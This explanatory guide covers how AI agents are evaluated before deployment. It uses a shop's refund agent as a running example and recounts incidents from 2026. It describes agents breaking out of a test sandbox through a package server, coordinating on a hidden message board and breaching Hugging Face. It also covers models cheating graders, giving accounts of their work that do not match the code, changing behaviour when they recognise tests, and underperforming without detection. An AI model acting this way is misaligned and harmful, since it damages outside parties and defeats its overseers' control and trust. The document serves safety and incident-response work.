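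Both companies recovered because a supplier still had a copy that the customer couldn't restore alone. The refund shop can avoid relying on a supplier in this way by rehearsing its own recovery in the sandbox. Someone plants the false rule, lets the agent pay a few simulated refunds and then asks the employees on duty to go through every step, from stopping the agent to retesting it. They should time how long the payments take to stop, because an agent that pays ten refunds an hour, each up to $50, can lose up to $500 for every hour of delay.

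## Do test results predict what an agent does in real use?

The shop decides whether to let the agent issue refunds without review by testing it on 1,850 requests in a sandbox. If the agent makes no wrong payments, the owner can calculate how often it might fail on more requests of the same kind. But real customers may send different kinds of requests, and the agent may behave differently when the money is real.

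Tests can overstate the problems an agent will cause in real use as well as understate them, because testers often choose unusually hard tasks on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With the default instructions on when to ask for approval, 3.0% of runs ended in an unintended outcome, such as leaked data or an unauthorised purchase. When OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work by its own staff, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of tasks. The two figures count different things, but 3.0% would probably be far too high a forecast for ordinary work.

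### Cleaner tasks and shorter runs

Each of the shop's test requests names one order and one fault. A real customer may give the wrong order number, complain about two parcels at once and then change their mind. Testers tend to leave out such requests because they need tasks a program can score.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found a hint of the difference when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some of METR's 38 hardest software tasks that no previously tested public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This was only one task, but the designers of a well-defined test usually make those choices for the model in advance.

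A sandbox can also be harsher than real use. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) warns against comparing error figures from its sandbox with those from live use, because the sandbox contains far more faults than the live system, which had only two in 15 days.

Test runs are often short. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step. It will finish a 20-step test correctly 98% of the time, but a 500-step job only 61% of the time. Real runs can be that long. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls. The calculation is crude because the chance of a mistake may change during a run. The shop should include a few test jobs as long as its longest real ones.

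### Missing people and missing agents

A scripted customer doesn't get angry or invent a new story after a refusal, as a real one might. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people the model was persuading were simulated.

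The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises. The model often (81%) asked the user for permission to take certain actions, and sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A real user might have said no, and the test can't show how Astra would have responded.

Tests of a single agent also miss what happens when agents interact. OpenAI gave models a browsing task and a simulated message board that contained instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the rates don't predict how often it would happen in real use. In internal testing, OpenAI had also noticed contact between agents working for the same user, but it says none of its measurements cover this.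 If the shop's refund agent and office assistant can reach each other, at least some tests should run them in the same sandbox.

### Leaked answers and faulty graders

A model may have seen a test's answers during training. For example, the fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench Verified are public. Answers to the shop's own tests can leak more directly, through notes the agent stored during an earlier test run, so each run should start with a clean memory.

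To check whether the test answers have leaked, the shop can write new requests of similar difficulty. If the agent passes 96% of the old requests and 85% of the new ones, it may have learned the old answers. The shop can also compare the test's date with the model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.1, so that model is unlikely to have learned the answers to a test written in July 2026.

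Graders make mistakes as well, and their mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, and an AI grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the correct ones. It will report a failure rate of 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. About 69% of the refunds it flags will be correct. OpenAI says only false alarms and artificial cases made to check its monitor have ever triggered the monitor's highest severity level.

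Some graders reward the wrong thing, such as length. On HealthBench Professional, a test of health advice for clinicians, longer answers can earn more points, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 57.2 to 51.8 once OpenAI adjusted for length. OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had configured the test incorrectly.

An agent can exploit a weak grader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with known scoring flaws. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. In other runs, peralice first thought the grader's reports of cheating were false alarms because the model's account of its work sounded honest, then found that the account didn't match the code. People who check a grader should therefore look at what the agent did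 before they read its explanation.

### How often do models recognise a test?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour to get good evaluation results, even when they are not being evaluated. Measuring whether a model can recognise a test is easier than measuring whether it behaves differently because of that.

One way to test whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether somebody would use the output or score it. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test was rated as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of three developers did better than its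 predecessors. Because the models were prompted, these scores are closer to an upper limit on how well they notice tests unprompted.

Another method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This catches cases where the model recognizes a test without being asked, but misses anything it doesn't write down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used this method on Astra. Li and colleagues also cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

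Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how Anthropic also examined internal activity when testing Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each test run, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the run as a test and made a concrete choice on that basis.

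The rates depend heavily on the method.

| Sign of recognition | Model | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the run a test when asked | GPT-5.2 | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Mentions a test in its reasoning (alignment tests) | GPT-5.2 | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Mentions a test in its reasoning (Apollo, maximum effort) | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% | Not reported |
| Shows awareness in its reasoning (simulated staff coding) | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | 0.76%, mixed models |
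| Internal activity linked to a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Not reported |

The GPT-5.2 figures come from Williams and colleagues, who found private tests as easy to recognise as public ones. Keeping a test secret therefore protects its answers but doesn't make it look like real use. Most giveaways were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

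### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

A model can write "this looks like a test" and then act exactly as it would have anyway. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the work, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that makes the result misleading. Another model sorts the cases by reading the reasoning, but OpenAI acknowledges that this can't prove what caused the behaviour.

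A better way to find the cause is to change what the model is told and run the test again. peralice added one line to a prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single environment, but it suggests that a new model can differ from its predecessor in how much its behaviour changes when told it is being tested.

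Researchers can also suppress the internal signals that appear when a model recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that suppressing these signals made that model more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

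Other evidence suggests that models often behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites research by Knecht and colleagues that found this in reasoning models. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI removed every task in which it found signs in either model's reasoning that the model recognized the test. This rules out stated recognition as the explanation for Astra's better result, but not recognition that didn't appear in the models' reasoning.

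A model may also behave worse in a test because it treats the test as a simulation. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes identified real errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the test overstates the danger. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

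Evaluators have responded by claiming less. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but said they weren't substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of another model. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but hardly estimates how that changed its behaviour. The complaint is fair, because the 43% figure is a reason to distrust the safety results, but readers can't work out from it how far or in which direction to correct them.

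The shop can easily run peralice's experiment by testing the same requests with and without a line saying that this is a test. If the line reduces wrong refunds, the agent will probably do worse with real customers than in the sandbox. If the line makes no difference, knowing about the test may not affect the agent's behavior, or the agent may already have recognized the test from details such as a customer named "Test Customer 1". The shop should therefore give its test orders realistic names, dates and prices before running the experiment.

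### Whether it can, and whether it always will

If the agent fails once to get round the $50 limit, that is weak evidence that it can't, because better instructions, more reasoning or another tool might have made the difference. When testers make too little effort, an agent looks less capable than it is. Li and colleagues found this even when measuring recognition, where some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on a standard set of questions than on questions chosen for each model. The tasks can also be inadequate, as when METR couldn't set an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability with its 38 tasks. A model might also hold back deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so undetected by monitors designed to catch it.

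A single good run overstates how reliably the agent will pay the right refund every day. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 0.05% of the time will both usually pass a test of 50 requests, but over 100,000 refunds the first would make about 500 mistakes and the second about 50. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same calculation and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in expected failures.

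A tester can score the same set of runs in two ways, as in *Humanity's First Exam*. The number of tasks the agent solved at least once helps show whether it has dangerous abilities, and the number it solved every time helps in deciding whether to leave it unattended.

### Testing on real records

The shop can bring its tests closer to real use in stages, each with more risk than the one before.

| Method | What is real | What is still missing |
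|---|---|---|
| Tasks from past records | The customers' requests | Live tools, and customers' reactions to the new agent |
| Shadow run | Today's requests and data | The effects of the agent's actions |
| Release to a small share of customers | Everything, for those customers | Enough cases to reveal rare failures |

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested the first method. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they used those rates as the forecast. After the model's release, the same grader measured the rates in its real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

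When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

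For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates didn't, so the method seems most useful for spotting change. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live system, rather than from changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The shop therefore has reason to copy its tools and settings carefully before it collects more requests.

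Even a huge sample will probably miss very rare events. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its next step depends on what its tools return, and letting an untested model use live tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 runs of a coding agent by OpenAI's staff. The simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only versions of online services. A judge model tried to identify the real run in each pair of real and simulated runs. It chose wrong 49.5% of the time, close to pure guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.

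With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones, which is a check on the simulator. The figures for the newer GPT-5.5 and Astra are forecasts, reported without later data from real use to check them against, so the case for this method is weaker for agents than for chat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists better benchmarks for predicting agents' real-world reliability among its research priorities.

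### Shadow runs and small releases

In a shadow run, the agent receives today's complaints and proposes refunds, but employees handle the complaints themselves. The agent's credentials should allow it only to read orders, and employees shouldn't see its proposals until they have decided.

Suppose the agent and the employees disagree on 40 of 1,000 complaints. A manager who reviews the 40 might find that the agent was wrong in 22, the employees were wrong in 13, and either answer was acceptable in five. Counting every disagreement as an agent error would have nearly doubled the agent's apparent error rate. The manager should also check some cases in which both agreed, since they may both have misread the same policy. A shadow run can't show what would have followed an action that the employee didn't take. If the agent would have asked for a photograph but the employee pays without one, nobody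 learns how the agent would have handled the customer's reply.

The shop might then limit the damage a bad agent could do by letting it handle only 5% of complaints, chosen at random so that it doesn't get only the easy ones. At 1,000 complaints a month, the agent would handle 50. If it fails 2% of the time, a month's trial has a 64% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it fails 0.2% of the time, the chance is only about 10%, so a trial this small can't quickly confirm that an agent is safe.

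A developer can start by monitoring how its own staff use the agent. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting subagents with those checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. A failure that rare would have at most a 17% chance of appearing at least once in the shop's 1,850 tests.

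Before each wider release, the shop should write down the failure rate it expects and then measure the real one by the same rules. It has to audit the refunds itself, because customers who receive too much money seldom complain. The 1,500 clean runs on ordinary requests in its gate imply a failure rate of at most about 0.2%, or two wrong payments in 1,000. If an audit of the first 1,000 real refunds finds seven wrong payments, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a 0.2% failure rate would produce seven or more in fewer than 1 in 200 such audits. The test requests probably differ from the real ones in some way that matters, and the seven cases are the best place to look for the difference. If five of them involve two orders in one message, the shop needs to add tests of such messages, and employees should approve those refunds until the agent passes.

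## How do you keep the test itself from doing harm?

A wrong refund in the shop's sandbox costs nothing as long as the agent stays inside it, and a refund agent has little reason to leave and little ability to do so. An agent that is good at breaking into computers is harder to contain, because the sandbox is itself a computer system with flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and data.

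### Why strong agents are dangerous to test

Developers measure a model's hacking ability to find out what safeguards it needs before release. If the model refuses to attack anything, they learn little about what it could do, so OpenAI ran its test with fewer refusals and without the filters that normally block risky hacking requests.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier things the longer they worked. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

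A rare failure is also more likely to occur at least once in a large test. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in an escape. If a developer runs each of the 898 tasks ten times, the chance of at least one escape is about 59%. This assumes that the runs are independent, but in July they weren't, because agents that found a way out told the others.

Testers who want to measure an agent's full ability have good reason to switch off refusals, but less reason to switch off monitoring, which can run without lowering the agent's score. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

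### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

An internal research model, never intended for release, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. The test gave them no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package server that OpenAI ran. The agents used flaws in that server to reach the internet, and left one another messages on it. OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates:

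| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, an agent stuck on an impossible spreadsheet task tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices some of this activity at about this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the package server, and OpenAI takes it offline |
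| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |

The agents were looking for answers to the test. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but some had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

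One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused, but it continued after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories, along with passwords and some internal data. They also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services, and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

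Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion themselves. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity. That statement describes the July alert, but the August account shows that OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem since May.

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed out that the test didn't reflect normal use because OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off. In later experiments, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Still, the attempt on 8 May came from an agent working on a spreadsheet, so tests that don't involve hacking also need a secure sandbox.

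After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed its most advanced training and began building more isolated sandboxes. It now requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and tests that use tools.

### Escapes at other companies

OpenAI had described another escape a day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub.

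In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, as Axios reported. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) also names Google, linking to a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini hacked three companies. It also links to an NPR report of a sandbox error in which Meta's AI breached an outside firm.

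Johnson also writes that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Nobody has published a count, so this is a guess, but it suggests the companies weren't watching their tests closely enough to know how many there were.

### What counts as a control incident?

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The centre for super intelligence standards at NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote it with the National Security Agency and CISA.

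Johnson calls "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's "now-preferred term" for AI. The three agencies define an SI agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions by itself towards a specified goal. It usually combines a generative model with software that gives the model tools. The definition doesn't require the agent to be smarter than a person, so the refund agent would qualify. The practices, though, are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they apply especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

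In an SI control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and these actions either break the operator's explicit or implied limits on the task or undermine human oversight. The incident doesn't have to involve hacking or harm an outsider. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outside parties. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

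Applied to the refund agent, the definitions would probably work like this:

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| The agent splits large refunds to avoid the approval limit, and nobody told it to | Control incident |
| An instruction hidden in a complaint makes the agent split the refunds | Not a control incident, because an attacker instructed it |
| Testers find a working key to the real payment service in the sandbox, but the agent hasn't used it | Near-miss |
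| The agent misreads an order and refunds $40 instead of $30 | Ordinary mistake |

The agencies don't count prompt injection as a control incident because they treat the AI system as the source of such incidents. In an injection, the attacker supplies the instruction, and the usual definition of a cybersecurity incident already covers attackers. The shop can respond to an injection by closing the attacker's way in, but a control incident has no attacker, and the same model may do the same thing again.

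Finding out whether anyone planted an instruction may take days of reading logs, so the shop should stop the agent first and classify the event later.

### The ten practices, stage by stage

The agencies group the practices into five stages, and the Hugging Face case illustrates each of them.

| Stage | Practices | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. trained and organised staff | Many agents shared one login to the package server |
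| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. checking and securing the monitors | Reasoning monitors were off, and agents obtained credentials from a security tool |
| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence; 6. limiting and shutting down the activity | OpenAI preserved the server's storage on 5 July, but had let the test run on after the June alert |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day |
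| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. notifying government; 10. informing the public | OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

Most of the technical controls under practice 1 limit what an agent can reach. Developers should give the agent only the access its task needs, run it on machines discarded after one use, and, where possible, restrict its network access to approved destinations. They should also look for places where agents could leave messages or copy a model's weights, the files that make up the model. Discarding the machines would have made a lasting message board harder to build, but the package server stayed in place between runs, so it would have needed to be discarded too.

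The agencies also tell developers to state the task's limits in the agent's instructions. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, agents made far fewer out-of-scope attacks when their instructions were clearer, but they still made some, so instructions can't replace the network controls.

Developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and should judge small flaws in the sandbox with that in mind. A person might need weeks to notice such a flaw, but agents can search for it in thousands of test runs at once.

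Under practice 2, organisations decide in advance what counts as an incident and how severe it is, hold drills and give outsiders a way to report problems. Clear criteria could have helped on 27 June, when staff had linked the activity to the test and still saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI staff are now supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

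### When can testing resume?

Under Practice 7, developers should "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". Restoring the old sandbox unchanged would not meet this condition, because the agent has already escaped from it.

Repairing the flaw that the agent used is also not enough. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the known weak points in the package server and restricted what agents could request from it. Tests resumed the next day, and within another day agents found a different way to reach the internet through the same server. OpenAI had closed particular routes, but its isolated sandbox still depended on a server connected to the internet.

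Rebuilding the server erased the messages but didn't change the behaviour the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the first message board, and severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that produced it. A developer should therefore expect a model that has escaped once to try again by another route.

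Before restarting, the developer needs to find out how the agents got out and what else they did, which means asking every team that might have seen something. In July, the leaders handling the response didn't realise how important the message board was, although an internal team had seen an agent using it in May. The developer also has to find and cancel any passwords or accounts the agents obtained, because the agents could use them again even from a sandbox that works properly.

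The next step is to repeat the escape against the repaired sandbox and confirm that it fails. This regression test covers only known escape routes. To find new ones, the agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls, but say developers should use AI systems for this only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. For example, a developer could put a harmless decoy outside the sandbox, on a network isolated from real systems, and see whether the agent reaches it.

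Strengthening containment means adding barriers that don't fail together. If an agent gets past each of two barriers once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, it gets past both once in 10,000. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package server, so the second barrier added much less protection than this calculation suggests.

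The developer should also test the monitors and the stop mechanism on the restarted runs by planting a forbidden action and timing how long it takes to halt every agent. The sandbox isn't ready if the on-call engineer has no authority to stop the test when the alarm goes off.

A series of clean runs afterwards proves little, as with refunds. Even after 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, and at that rate running all 898 ExploitGym tasks once would produce about nine escapes. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on inspecting and attacking the system for evidence of containment, and should keep the first restarted tests small. It could begin with a few closely watched agents and leave out the tasks that nobody has solved.

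OpenAI took a more gradual approach after the July incident. By late August, some research was slowly resuming under new controls. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, remained on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft.

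Someone also has to decide when to stop a test and when to restart it. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be more involved in pausing and restarting projects, after staff have told them the risks. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It makes sense to separate the two powers. Any on-call engineer should be able to stop a test, because a needless stop wastes some hours of work. Restarting should need approval from someone who has seen the evidence and isn't responsible for the deadline, as with the shop's gate.

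The condition has drawbacks. OpenAI said its stricter controls slowed research, and a developer that can't test a model doesn't know how dangerous it is. Requiring proof that escape is impossible would end such testing. The agencies say that some practices may depend on an incident's severity. If the shop finds an unused payment key in its sandbox, it can cancel the key, search for others, confirm that the sandbox can't reach the real service and resume the same day. If an agent has broken into another company, testing should stop for much longer.

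### Can AI systems guard other AI systems?

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests because of the amount of data. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop favoured combining people, technical controls and AI systems. Johnson reads the new guidance as a warning against relying on AI monitors alone, but the passage quoted in support is about using AI systems to attack the controls.

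The Hugging Face case gives some support to both sides. People alone weren't enough, because staff investigated the June alert and let the test continue. OpenAI's estimate that its monitors would have caught the agents in time favours automation. But OpenAI made that estimate after the incident, and it used what it had learned about the incident to improve the monitors in its investigation. AI monitors are probably necessary at this scale, but a network block keeps working when they miss something.

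### Who should audit the tests?

The agencies advise developers to work with independent auditors. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established security firms. After the July incident, OpenAI used CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check what the agents had done to the computer systems, and METR and Redwood Research to study why the models had behaved that way.

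Those jobs require different skills, so replacing one kind of auditor with the other would leave a gap. Independence is a harder problem. OpenAI engaged all three organisations itself, and an auditor that needs a developer's permission to see its models has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Publishing the terms of the work, as METR and Redwood Research planned to do, at least lets readers judge how much access the auditors had.

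### Should reporting be compulsory?

The ten practices, including the one on notifying government, are voluntary. The UK takes a similar approach. The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help develop standards and isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

Voluntary guidance is easier to revise than compulsory rules, which is useful while containment methods are changing quickly. But a company that reports an escape attracts bad publicity it might have avoided by keeping quiet. Near-misses are especially easy to hide because outsiders don't notice them. Without consistent reports, nobody can tell whether escapes are becoming rarer. Governments could make reporting compulsory and leave the technical methods voluntary, so the need for flexibility is a weak argument against compulsory reporting.

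### What about the companies that get hacked?

Parnes (2026) complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But these are tasks for the company whose agent escaped, and the victim may not know which company that is.

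Hugging Face had to begin its response without OpenAI's help. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model running on its own computers to counter the attack. SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a readiness checklist whether a firm could switch to a model it controls if its usual provider refused to analyse the attacker's files. SANS also asks whether the firm's plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what to tell customers.

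NIST has not settled how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. In November, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed this as future work. Hugging Face belonged to none of these groups in this incident. Nine days after the break-in began, it learned from OpenAI whose agents were responsible.

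## What do the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries advise?

The US practices on control incidents are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. The online shop only runs an agent, so the official advice that fits it best is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from the Five Eyes cyber agencies dated 1 May 2026. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have long shared intelligence. According to *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, the 30-page document is the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

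The advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and the National Security Agency in the US, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK. It is meant for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, and creates no legal duty.

The agencies suggest first asking whether a repetitive job needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it. If half of the shop's complaints are about one badly packed lamp, better packaging would prevent them without an agent.

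### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five groups. The last column below applies each one to the shop.

| Risk | What can go wrong | One of the agencies' examples | A check for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job needs, or somebody steals its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings | List everything its key opens, and remove what it never uses |
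| Design and configuration | The builders set roles, permissions or boundaries badly | An outdated list of approved commands lets an agent run more than its builders intended | Try to reach the refund function from the office assistant |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, or an attacker steers it | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots | Tell it to close complaints quickly, and see whether it skips the identity check |
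| Structure | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents keep passing one another unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources | Make the order lookup fail, and see whether the agent invents an order |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an action | Several agents approve a payment, and the logs are in fragments | Plant a wrong refund and try to explain it from the logs |

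The groups overlap, and the agencies' structural scenario involves several of them. A small flaw makes a team of agents replan the same job repeatedly. The extra tool calls strain the system until parts of it fail, and some agents fill the gaps with invented output that others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back to the team. This could happen even if each agent had passed its own tests.

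For failures like this, the agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe interactions between components, people and controls. An analyst at the shop would go through each control and ask, for example, what happens if an employee's approval never comes, comes too late or applies to the wrong refund.

Accountability also affects rollback. If the shop can't tell whether the model, a tool or another agent caused a wrong payment, it doesn't know which part to restore.

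### Testing after a change

The agencies advise evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy and under changing conditions, "including changes in tool, models and resource access". This covers four of the five parts of a configuration but doesn't mention the fifth, the harness, although moving a model to another harness can change its attack success rate several times over.

They also recommend basing test scenarios on realistic threats, varying when tests take place and whether other agents are present, and evaluating capabilities continuously during development. To see everything an agent can do, testers can give it more time to reason or use best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best result from several tries. These methods show the agent's best performance, not how it usually behaves.

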